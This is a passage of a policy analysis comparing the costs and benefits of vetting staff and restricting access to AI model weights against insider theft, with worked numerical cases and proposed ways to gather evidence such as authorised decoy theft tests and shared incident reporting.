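Nobody has measured those two rates, but a developer can work out how accurately it needs to guess them. The imaginary developer from the earlier examples has 1,000 staff who can reach its weights and a 5 percent chance of an insider theft each year. If each theft does $2 billion of damage, double the earlier figure, its expected annual loss is $100 million.

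### Where the numbers come from

The number of staff is realistic. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) assumed that around 1,000 employees of a leading American AI company worked with model weights in their daily research.

The 5 percent is a guess, and the public record rules out only much higher values. If five leading developers had each faced that risk each year from 2023 to 2025, the chance of no theft would have been 46 percent, so the guess is compatible with the lack of confirmed cases in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At 20 percent, the chance of no theft would have been under 4 percent, although victims may have missed or concealed some thefts.

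A forecast gives a similar figure, though on very thin evidence. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, six forecasters put the chance that some leading laboratory's weights would be stolen or leaked before 2030 at 65 percent. That works out to about 19 percent a year over five years for the whole industry, or 4 percent a year for each of five equally exposed developers. But the question also counts thefts by outside hackers and accidental leaks, so their figure for insiders alone would be lower.

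The $2 billion could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so $2 billion is about 22 days of sales. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors are expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion. A theft that cut that value by 1 percent would cost shareholders $10 billion. On the other hand, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes a future in which running a model on the scale of today's leading services costs far more than training it. In that case, stealing the weights would save a rival only a small part of its total costs.

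| Input | Starting value | Basis | Better value, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with access | 1,000 | Dean's assumption | None |
| Yearly chance of theft | 5% | Guess | None |
| Damage from a theft | $2 billion | Guess | None |
| Yearly cost of continuous vetting | $83,400 | DCSA's fee of $83.40 per person | About $1.5 million for a private developer |
| Thefts that vetting prevents | 5% | Guess that a tenth of thieves have visible problems and the developer acts on half of those | 12%, if managers also report unhappy staff |
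| Yearly cost of restrictions | $16.5 million | Ten security engineers, plus ten minutes a day from everyone with access | None |
| Thefts that restrictions prevent | 90% | Guess | Lower if unofficial copies exist |

### Why 60 to 1 is misleading

At the starting values, continuous vetting prevents $5 million of expected loss a year for $83,400, a return of about 60 to 1. Access restrictions prevent $90 million for $16.5 million, a return of about 5.5 to 1, but their net benefit is $73.5 million, compared with $4.9 million for vetting. With the restrictions in place, vetting everyone would still prevent 5 percent of the remaining $10 million of expected loss, or $0.5 million, which is six times what the vetting costs.

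But a private developer couldn't get that return, because it has to pay its own staff to follow up alerts. With a four-person team, the whole programme costs about $1.5 million a year by the earlier estimate. At that price, vetting returns 3.3 to 1, which is less than the restrictions return. If the developer already had the restrictions, vetting all 1,000 people would cost three times as much as it saved.

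### Restricting first and vetting the few who remain

The developer could instead cut its access list to 50 people, vet only them, and have the other 950 use the model through a protected interface. Suppose this doubles the engineering cost to $10 million a year, and the 950 each lose two minutes a day to the interface, worth $2.2 million a year in total. The remaining 50 each lose ten minutes a day, worth about $0.6 million a year in total. The total cost is $12.8 million a year, $3.7 million less than restrictions that slow down all 1,000.

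If the shorter list roughly halved the risk, as in the earlier example with 50 administrators, it would cut the remaining $10 million of expected loss to about $5 million.

Reinvestigating the 50 every five years would cost $32,300 a year at the government's Top Secret price. On the same pessimistic assumption that a tenth of thieves have visible problems, these reviews would stop 2 percent of thefts and save $100,000. Continuous vetting would stop 5 percent and save $250,000. Its fee for 50 people is $4,170, and paying for a fifth of a specialist's time to handle the alerts would bring the total cost to about $54,000.

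| Option | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet all 1,000 | $1.5 million | $5 million | $3.5 million |
| Restrictions for all 1,000 | $16.5 million | $90 million | $73.5 million |
| Restrictions, and vet all 1,000 | $18 million | $90.5 million | $72.5 million |
| Restrictions, with access cut to 50 | $12.8 million | $95 million | $82.2 million |
| The same, with continuous vetting of the 50 | $12.8 million | $95.3 million | $82.4 million |

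Vetting becomes worthwhile again after the access list is cut because each person checked now accounts for $100,000 of expected loss, up from $10,000 when 1,000 people had access. The gain from vetting is still small. Most of the advantage over restricting all 1,000 people comes from the shorter list and from slowing down fewer people.

That advantage depends on a good interface. If it slowed each of the 950 researchers by ten minutes a day instead of two, the net benefit would be no higher than with 1,000 people on the list.

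### Break-even points

At DCSA's fee, vetting pays for itself if it prevents more than about 0.08 percent of thefts, or one in 1,200. If vetting costs $1.5 million, it has to prevent 1.5 percent, which is still modest. But if the developer already has restrictions for all 1,000 staff, vetting everyone at that cost has to prevent 15 percent of the remaining thefts. That is more than the 12 percent estimate based on job dissatisfaction in CERT's cases.

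The table gives the break-even points for each measure on its own. The last column holds fixed the 5 percent chance of theft and each measure's assumed effectiveness.

| Measure | Share of thefts it must prevent | Damage a theft must do |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous vetting at the government fee | 0.08% | $33 million |
| Continuous vetting at $1.5 million | 1.5% | $600 million |
| Restrictions for all 1,000 | 16.5% | $367 million |
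| Restrictions, with access cut to 50 | 12.8% | $269 million |

If a theft would cause $2 billion in damage, restrictions for all 1,000 are worth buying when the yearly chance of theft is above 0.9 percent, or about one theft a century.

A developer can also use the damage threshold to decide when to relax restrictions on an old model. If the damage from a theft fell as fast as the cost of training an equivalent model, about fourfold a year, it would drop from $2 billion to $367 million in about 15 months. But relaxing the restrictions saves little unless researchers still use the old model.

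### Which inputs change the ranking

The next table changes one input at a time. The first row uses the starting values, except that vetting costs $1.5 million.

| Change | Vetting: return per dollar | Restrictions: return per dollar | Vetting: net benefit | Restrictions: net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.33 | $5.45 | $3.5 million | $73.5 million |
| Vetting costs only the government fee | $60 | $5.45 | $4.9 million | $73.5 million |
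| Vetting prevents 12% of thefts | $8.00 | $5.45 | $10.5 million | $73.5 million |
| Restrictions prevent 50% of thefts | $3.33 | $3.03 | $3.5 million | $33.5 million |
| Restrictions cost each person an hour a day | $3.33 | $1.22 | $3.5 million | $16 million |
| Theft is a tenth as likely, or a tenth as damaging | $0.33 | $0.55 | −$1 million | −$7.5 million |
| Theft does ten times the damage | $33 | $55 | $48.5 million | $883.5 million |

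The ranking by return per dollar could easily change because it depends on the cost and effectiveness of both measures. The cost of handling alerts matters most because it is so uncertain. The two measures tie when vetting costs $917 per person, and the four-person team pushes the cost above that. If the developer could buy interviews at government prices and ordered one for every alert, vetting would cost $139 per person and return 36 to 1.

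A team of four may be too large. The expected 45 actionable alerts a year come to only about 11 for each member, although the team would also have to sort through harmless alerts and handle disputes. With two specialists, the programme would cost $0.8 million to $1.1 million, and the measures would be about equally cost-effective. But two extra resignations a year would reduce the return on vetting to 2 to 1, and seven would eliminate its net benefit.

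The ranking by net benefit is much more robust. Restrictions have the higher net benefit unless they prevent less than 20 percent of thefts or take more than 71 minutes a day from each of the 1,000 people. Vetting also does better when the expected loss is below about $18 million, but its cost of $1.5 million a year would then exceed its savings, so the developer should buy neither.

All of these figures assume that a thief who can't copy the weights gives up, but he might take something else. In *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the US Department of Justice alleges that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charges are unproven, but limits on access to the weights would not stop someone from recording a meeting. If half of the thieves whom restrictions blocked stole ideas instead, and did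 a fifth as much damage, the restrictions would save $81 million instead of $90 million, and their return would fall from 5.5:1 to 4.9:1.

### A small laboratory

Now suppose the laboratory has 200 staff, which is Dean's figure for the leading Chinese AI company in 2024. If each person is as likely to steal as before, the yearly chance of a theft is 1 percent. If the laboratory's model is also less valuable, so that a theft would do $500 million of damage, the expected loss is $5 million a year.

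The full restrictions would not be worth buying. The cost of lost time falls to $2.3 million, but the engineering still costs $5 million, so the laboratory would pay $7.3 million to prevent $4.5 million of loss. For the restrictions to break even, a theft would have to do $811 million of damage, more than twice the threshold for the larger developer.

Vetting just about pays. With half of one specialist's time and the questionnaire, it would cost about $180,000 and prevent $250,000 of loss.

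A simpler restriction would do better than either. The laboratory could employ one security engineer, keep ten people on the access list and have the other 190 use an ordinary protected interface. This would cost about $1.1 million, including lost time. If it prevented only half of thefts, it would save $2.5 million, for a net benefit of about $1.4 million. A small laboratory should start by removing access that people rarely use, and leave the elaborate engineering until its models are worth more.

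### A state-backed recruiter

Anthropic has warned investors that people might get jobs there under false identities and that outsiders might pressure its employees to share sensitive data, CBS News reports. A foreign intelligence service could do both, and it could also bribe employees. Dean keeps RAND's estimates of attackers' budgets of up to $10 million for a standard state operation and up to $1 billion for a top-priority one. Even the smaller budget would pay for several million-dollar bribes.

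Dean assumed that 0.5 percent of staff with access to a leading American company's most sensitive research were already compromised, rising to 1 percent in 2026. He based the first figure roughly on the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 such staff would have five compromised people. If each had a one-in-ten chance of trying to copy the weights in a given year, and half of attempts succeeded, the developer could expect one theft every four years on average. If each theft cost $2 billion, the expected loss would be $500 million a year.

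That rate is probably too high for recent years. If five developers had faced it from 2023 to 2025, the chance of no theft would have been about 2 percent, though thefts could have gone unnoticed. Dean's estimate is also about people who leak research ideas, which are much easier to take than weights.

Vetting would work less well against recruits with prepared cover stories. Evidence of foreign ties may also come late. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that Linwei Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023. He had already uploaded most of the Google files he took by then.

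Suppose vetting prevents only 1 percent of these thefts. Restrictions would also be weaker, because a recruiter can approach a second employee or bring in hackers, so suppose they prevent 60 percent.

| Measure against the recruiter | Extra yearly cost | Extra loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions for all 1,000 | $16.5 million | $300 million |
| Then vetting all 1,000 | $1.5 million | $2 million |
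| Or cutting access to 50 and vetting only them | $54,000 for the vetting | $2 million |

Restrictions now return 18 to 1. The last row assumes that the recruiter turns to the 50 people who still have access, so the shorter list does not reduce the number of attempts. Dean thought it plausible that even a group of 200 closely watched employees would include a spy or someone acting under coercion. The shorter list still helps because vetting the people on it costs the developer far less.

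A large threat can also justify measures that would otherwise cost too much. By the earlier estimate, rules as strict as the highest levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe could cost $55 million a year in lost research time, far more than the $10 million of expected loss that remains under access restrictions in the basic case. Against the recruiter, the remaining expected loss is $200 million, and stricter rules would save another $150 million if they raised the share of thefts prevented from 60 to 90 percent.

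### A developer that counts only its own losses

Suppose the developer would bear only $300 million of the $2 billion, while customers, other companies and the public bore the rest. Its expected loss is then $15 million a year. Restrictions for all 1,000 would save it $13.5 million and cost $16.5 million, so it would not buy them. Vetting would save it $750,000 and cost $1.5 million, so it would not buy that either. If everyone's losses are counted, the restrictions would have a net benefit of $73.5 million a year.

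Dean expected similar behaviour from leading American companies, because they would gain more from giving employees broad access to weights than from tightening security until 2026, when the models would become valuable enough to reverse this. In the worked case, the developer gains more from tightening security once its own share of the damage exceeds 18 percent, or $367 million.

Access to government vetting, which Mitch and colleagues proposed, would have only a modest effect. The developer would buy vetting at DCSA's fee, which would prevent $5 million of loss overall. A subsidy of just over $3 million a year for the restrictions would prevent $90 million. The developer might not need the subsidy if it found a cheaper design. Cutting access to 50 people would cost it $12.8 million and prevent $14.3 million of its own losses, so it would choose that option even if it ignored losses to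 others.

Some developers have a duty to consider more than their own losses. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects and its stated public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty does not specify how much weight other people's losses should get, but in this example, a developer that valued each dollar of those losses at only four cents would find restrictions for all 1,000 staff worth buying.

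## What evidence would settle which measure protects more

Thefts are so rare that a trial comparing vetting with access restrictions would have to be impossibly large. In such a trial, developers would apply a measure to half of their staff, leave the other half as they are, and count the thefts in each group.

### Why counting thefts cannot work

Suppose a measure halves the rate of theft, and the developers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this (the trial's power) with a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect where there is none. Call the number of thefts in the untreated group a. The treated group is the same size and has a/2 thefts. The logarithm of the ratio between the two counts has a true value of ln 2 = 0.693 and a standard error of about √(1/a + 2/a) = √(3/a). The true value has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the 5 percent level plus 0.84 for the power). Solving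 0.693 = 2.80 × √(3/a) gives a = 49.

The two groups therefore need about 73 thefts between them, 49 in the untreated group and 24 in the other. If the untreated group has one theft per 1,000 staff-years, each group needs 49,000 staff-years. Five developers with 1,000 staff each could put 2,500 people in each group, and the trial would last almost 20 years. At the rate in the worked comparison, one theft per 20,000 staff-years, it would last about 390 years.

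| True effect of the measure | Thefts needed in the untreated group | Staff-years per group at 1 theft per 1,000 | Staff-years per group at 1 theft per 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 90% of thefts | 16 | 16,000 | 325,000 |
| Prevents 50% | 49 | 49,000 | 980,000 |
| Prevents 5% | 6,100 | 6.1 million | 122 million |

Vetting is much harder to test this way than restrictions, because its likely effect is smaller. If vetting prevents 5 percent of thefts, even the US government, with about 3.8 million people in continuous vetting, would need more than three years to test it at the higher theft rate, and would have to leave half of those people unvetted.

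A trial also misses any theft that nobody discovers. Suppose the untreated group discovers 12 of its 49 thefts, while the treated group has better logs and discovers all 24 of its thefts. The trial would record twice as many thefts in the treated group, even though the measure cut theft by about half.

Developers can measure the separate steps of a theft, such as whether a copy of the weights gets out or whether anyone acts on an alert.

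### Authorised attempts at theft

A developer can estimate s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by asking trusted employees to try to steal a model. To avoid risking real weights, it can use a decoy file of random numbers that is the same size and guarded the same way. Only a few supervisors need to know about the test.

Thirty attempts would probably be enough. If the restrictions stopped 27 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share stopped would run from 74 to 97 percent. This would strongly favour restrictions, because in the worked comparison they had a higher net benefit than vetting if they prevented more than 20 percent of thefts. If they stopped only six attempts, the interval would be 10 to 37 percent, and vetting might have the higher net benefit. At two weeks of an employee's time per attempt, all 30 would cost about $650,000.

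*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar exercise at Google. It tested a system that Google has used since 2018 to spot staff opening files that people in their position rarely open. Fifteen volunteers spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own area of work. One of the four scenarios involved looking for AI research, including source code and model weights. If analysts audited ten of the company's more than 100,000 employees a day, the system would lead them to three or four of the 15 volunteers.

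That works out to a detection chance of about 2 percent a day, close to the 1 or 2 percent assumed in the earlier example of a slow copy under an egress limit. The result is encouraging but uncertain, since finding four of only 15 volunteers is compatible with a true overall detection rate from 11 to 52 percent. Kantchelian and colleagues also assumed that analysts would recognise every attacker they audited. They acknowledge that the system can't detect someone who takes files relevant to his own job, as nearly four-fifths of the thieves in CERT's 48 cases did. Because Google forbade the volunteers to take anything out, the exercise could not test limits on copying.

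In a 2021 experiment, MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, had 150 employees search a live company network for sensitive internal information and send it out while trying not to get caught (*Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat*, 2024). One group had an innocent reason, a task for a government customer. Another had nearly the same instructions but sent the information to a competitor, and a third did the same with expert knowledge of computer security.

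MITRE concluded that neither anomaly detection nor software meant to stop data leaks helped to detect insider risk. Google's result seems to contradict this because the two tests measured different things. Google's system had to pick out people who were looking in unusual places, while MITRE compared people who did the same thing for different reasons. A system that looks for unusual activity can't be expected to reveal a motive. A developer should include an innocent group like MITRE's in its own test, to measure how often a restriction or an alarm stops honest work.

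The people running the detection system also shouldn't know which activity is part of the test. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, describes such a test from a Pentagon research programme. The researchers searched two months of records on about 5,500 real employees. An independent team led by CERT had added made-up insider activity, modelled on real cases, and identified it to them only after the results were in.

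The best methods ranked a malicious day of one person's activity above an innocent one about 98 percent of the time. But only 0.08 percent of these person-days were malicious. The 50 that the system ranked most suspicious included at most about three malicious ones, 65 times as many as chance would give, so an investigator would still have spent most of their time on honest people.

Such tests can measure only part of d, the chance that vetting removes a would-be thief in time, because none of these volunteers was a real thief who had debts or was working with a foreign recruiter. With a volunteer's consent, a developer could add a fictitious lawsuit or debt to its own alert queue and see whether, and how soon, the reviewers limit the volunteer's access. A quick response to nearly every test alert would favour vetting. If the reviewers left most of the alerts unanswered for months, record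 checks would protect little, whatever they found.

### Introducing restrictions team by team

A developer can measure how much access restrictions reduce research by introducing them one team at a time, in random order, and comparing each team's output before and after. This needs its own study because a test of whether the restrictions work does not measure the research lost.

If 20 teams make the change over a year, and a team's monthly output typically varies by 20 percent around its average, the comparison could reliably detect a fall in output of about 7 percent. That threshold rises somewhat once the analysis allows for changes that affect every team. A loss of ten minutes a day would go undetected, because it is 2 percent of an eight-hour day. But in the worked comparison, restrictions did better than vetting unless they took more than 71 minutes a day, or about 15 percent. The comparison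 of teams would easily detect a fall that large, which would favour vetting, and finding no fall would favour restrictions.

The study would cost about $250,000, perhaps one analyst for a year. Leaving half of the developer's staff unrestricted for an extra six months to get better data would add about $22 million to its expected loss. The developer should therefore randomise the order in which teams are restricted without slowing the rollout.

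The main weakness is the measure of output, because a team can finish more experiments by choosing easier ones. Restrictions on one team will also affect the output of teams that share work with it.

This design is poor at detecting extra resignations, which could be the largest hidden cost of vetting. If a developer vetted 500 people and left 500 others unvetted, and a tenth of staff normally left each year, it could reliably detect an increase only if vetting led to about 27 or more extra resignations. But seven among all 1,000 would be enough to eliminate the net benefit of vetting. To detect an increase that small, several developers would have to pool their figures over many years.

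### Blind review of past cases

The earlier answers about whether a record check would have exposed Linwei Ding or Anthony Levandowski were guesses made with hindsight. Independent reviewers could give more reliable answers if they didn't know who the thieves were.

Researchers would collect the records that existed before each of 50 thefts and mix them with the records of 50 honest people in similar jobs. Three reviewers would each read all 100 files and say whose access they would remove. At two hours per file and $200 an hour, the reviews would cost $120,000. Obtaining the records would add to that and might be the hardest part, because the honest people would have to consent and some employers would refuse.

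In the worked comparison, vetting at $1.5 million a year gives a better return per dollar than restrictions once it prevents about 8 percent of thefts. If the reviewers removed none of the 50 thieves, the true removal rate would probably be below 7 percent, which would favour restrictions. If they removed 25 thieves and hardly any honest people, vetting would give the better return and would also be worth adding to existing restrictions.

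A separate panel could read how each theft happened and judge which restrictions would have blocked it. These reviewers can't be blind in the same way, because they have to know the thief's route. They should also say what the thief could have tried next if blocked. Both panels would see only cases in which the thief was caught, which would make vetting in particular look more effective than it is.

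### Shared records of incidents and near misses

Developers could also report incidents to a neutral body that removed their names. NASA has long run a similar confidential system for airlines and pilots to report aviation safety problems. Reporting might take a quarter of one specialist's time at each developer, or about $60,000 a year.

Such a pool could include the number of people who had access and stole nothing, which the public collections lack. If five developers together had 5,000 people with access and found no theft in three years, they could be 95 percent confident that the rate of discovered thefts was below one per 5,000 staff-years. That would help to bound q, the yearly chance that a person attempts a theft, but only for thefts the developers could discover.

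Failed attempts would add some information, but slowly. At one attempt per 10,000 people a year, these developers would see one every two years. They should therefore also report more common events, such as unofficial copies of the weights, refused access requests, and vetting alerts that led to a loss of access.

Evidence that technical limits stopped most theft attempts by people with clean records would favour access restrictions. Frequent unofficial copies of the weights would weaken the case for restrictions. If several attempts followed alerts that nobody had acted on in time, faster vetting would look more valuable.

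The pool's greatest weakness is that companies have reason to leave incidents out. A report about a near miss could help a plaintiff or alarm a customer. Developers with better monitoring would also report more incidents, so they might look less safe than developers that noticed nothing.

### Expert estimates and the SCITE programme

A developer without measurements can ask experts for estimates. *Insider threat modeling* gives an example in which a defender estimates how an attacker would react to each defence. Anomaly detection combined with tracking where data goes has an expected value of 8.8, compared with −10.65 for security training and −48.22 for random audits. Every input is someone's judgement, so the ranking is less precise than it looks.

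In a 2019 study by Greitzer, Purl and colleagues, *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure*, thirteen specialists rated how worrying 202 warning signs were, and seven of them each ranked 45 invented cases that combined several signs. Unusual data transfers moved a case up the ranking most, with a weight of 0.33. Criminal records and financial problems each had a weight of 0.07, too small to distinguish from no effect.

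These experts apparently saw more danger in what people do with data than in what a record check finds, which gives some support to monitoring and limits on copying. But the study measured experts' beliefs about thieves. Greitzer and colleagues call their results proxies and say the models need testing on real data in which researchers know who the threats are.

The US government has tried to make this kind of estimate more rigorous. In 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, invited proposals for a programme called SCITE. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2015) observed that officials were already looking beyond continuous evaluation, though it was still years from full use. SCITE ran from March 2016 to December 2019 (IARPA, 2021).

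One part of SCITE developed mathematical models that forecast how accurate an insider-detection system would be. A model combines the chance that an employee is a threat, the chance that a threat shows some sign, such as working at odd hours, and the chance that a detector notices that sign, for instance by counting remote logins after 9 p.m. It also specifies how many detectors must agree before an investigator looks at someone. By simulating many workforces, researchers can estimate recall, the share of threats that the system flags, and precision, the share of flagged people who are threats.

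Three teams competed in the first phase, on test problems from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In *Inference Enterprise Modeling for Insider Threat Detection Systems*, Matsumoto, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain that their team handled incomplete or conflicting data by searching for the combination of probabilities that best fitted all of it. Buede, Axelrad and colleagues (2018) report in *Inference enterprise models* that this approach achieved winning scores.

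Ruttenberg, Blumstein and colleagues (2017) found in *Probabilistic Modeling of Insider Threat Detection Systems* that their model's forecasts depended heavily on the chance that a real threat shows a given sign. Nobody has this number for vetting, and the earlier guesses put this chance, d, anywhere from 5 to 25 percent. They also used their model to redesign an existing detection system and found settings that made it nearly twice as good, so forecasting can be useful even before anyone catches a thief.

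SCITE's other part developed active indicators, which are events that an employer stages because a spy and an honest employee are likely to respond differently. In *Using alternate reality games to find a needle in a haystack*, Matthews, Wasko and colleagues (2021) tested these indicators by email in a role-playing game where each participant took a turn as an honest employee and as an insider threat. Offers of useful information or access worked best. For example, people playing the threat were more likely to apply for an administrator's post. Real spies may be more cautious than people playing them, and an employer that sets traps for its staff may lose their trust.

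IARPA describes the use of both SCITE methods by a government body and a company as a key accomplishment. That use shows the methods are practical, but not how many insiders they caught. SCITE also forecast the accuracy of detection rather than comparing vetting with limits on copying.

A developer could score experts' forecasts, as SCITE did. Before the 30 authorised attempts, it could ask ten experts to predict how many would succeed. It could then give more weight to the most accurate forecasters' estimates of quantities that no test can measure, such as d. Two days of each expert's time at $2,000 a day would cost $40,000 in total. If the best forecasters all put d below 8 percent and expected restrictions to stop most thefts, restrictions would be the better choice on every measure. If they put d well above 15 percent, there would be a case for vetting everyone even after the developer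 had built the restrictions.

### What the US government doesn't know about its own vetting

The US government vets more people than any other organization in the evidence so far and should be able to supply a value for d, but even its basic records have been unreliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 305 statistics that seven agencies had to report for one quarter of 2024. Its report, *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), found 39 percent of them inaccurate and 24 percent incomplete. The agencies were not chosen at random, but together they report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances.

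Some errors were large. The Treasury reported opening 51 Top Secret investigations of its own staff, but its case files showed six. DCSA dropped the slowest tenth of cases from each stage separately, which made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. It has since corrected the method.

The most relevant missing figure is how long agencies take to remove someone's access after validating an alert that suggests an imminent threat. Agencies are supposed to report this, but six of the seven had incomplete data, and DCSA's computer systems did not record it at all. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether continuous vetting leads agencies to remove access within the 60 days that a thief might need to prepare.

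The office that oversees clearances told GAO that it used its data to judge progress only on speed, though it expects new performance measures to help it assess other goals. None of the eight kinds of data that GAO examined counts the spies or thieves that vetting exposed, so even perfectly accurate figures would measure the programme's activity rather than how well it protects secrets.

A private laboratory with about 45 actionable alerts a year could gather better evidence at almost no cost by recording in a spreadsheet when each alert arrived, what the reviewers found and when they limited anyone's access. A typical delay of a few days between the alert and the limit on access would support vetting, while a delay of several months would favour spending the money on restrictions.

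### What disclosure rules and audits would reveal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against both insiders and outsiders, though they may leave out details that would help an attacker. They must also report certain incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so the state's figures would probably not include a theft by a rival that quietly copied a model.

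Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models agree to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office, normally within five days. But these reports are not public, and they cover incidents that have already happened. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The fall in a developer's share price after such a disclosure would be useful evidence of D, the damage, but not of which measure prevents more thefts.

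If five developers each have a 5 percent yearly chance of an insider theft, rules like these would reveal at most one case every four years on average. They would be more useful if each report also gave the number of people with access, any earlier vetting alert about the thief, and how much the thief had copied before anyone noticed.

An outside auditor could run the 30 authorised attempts itself and publish only how many succeeded. This would give the public a direct estimate of s without describing any defences. Ordinary security audits wouldn't provide that estimate, because they mostly check whether a control exists, as the auditors did at the NSA.
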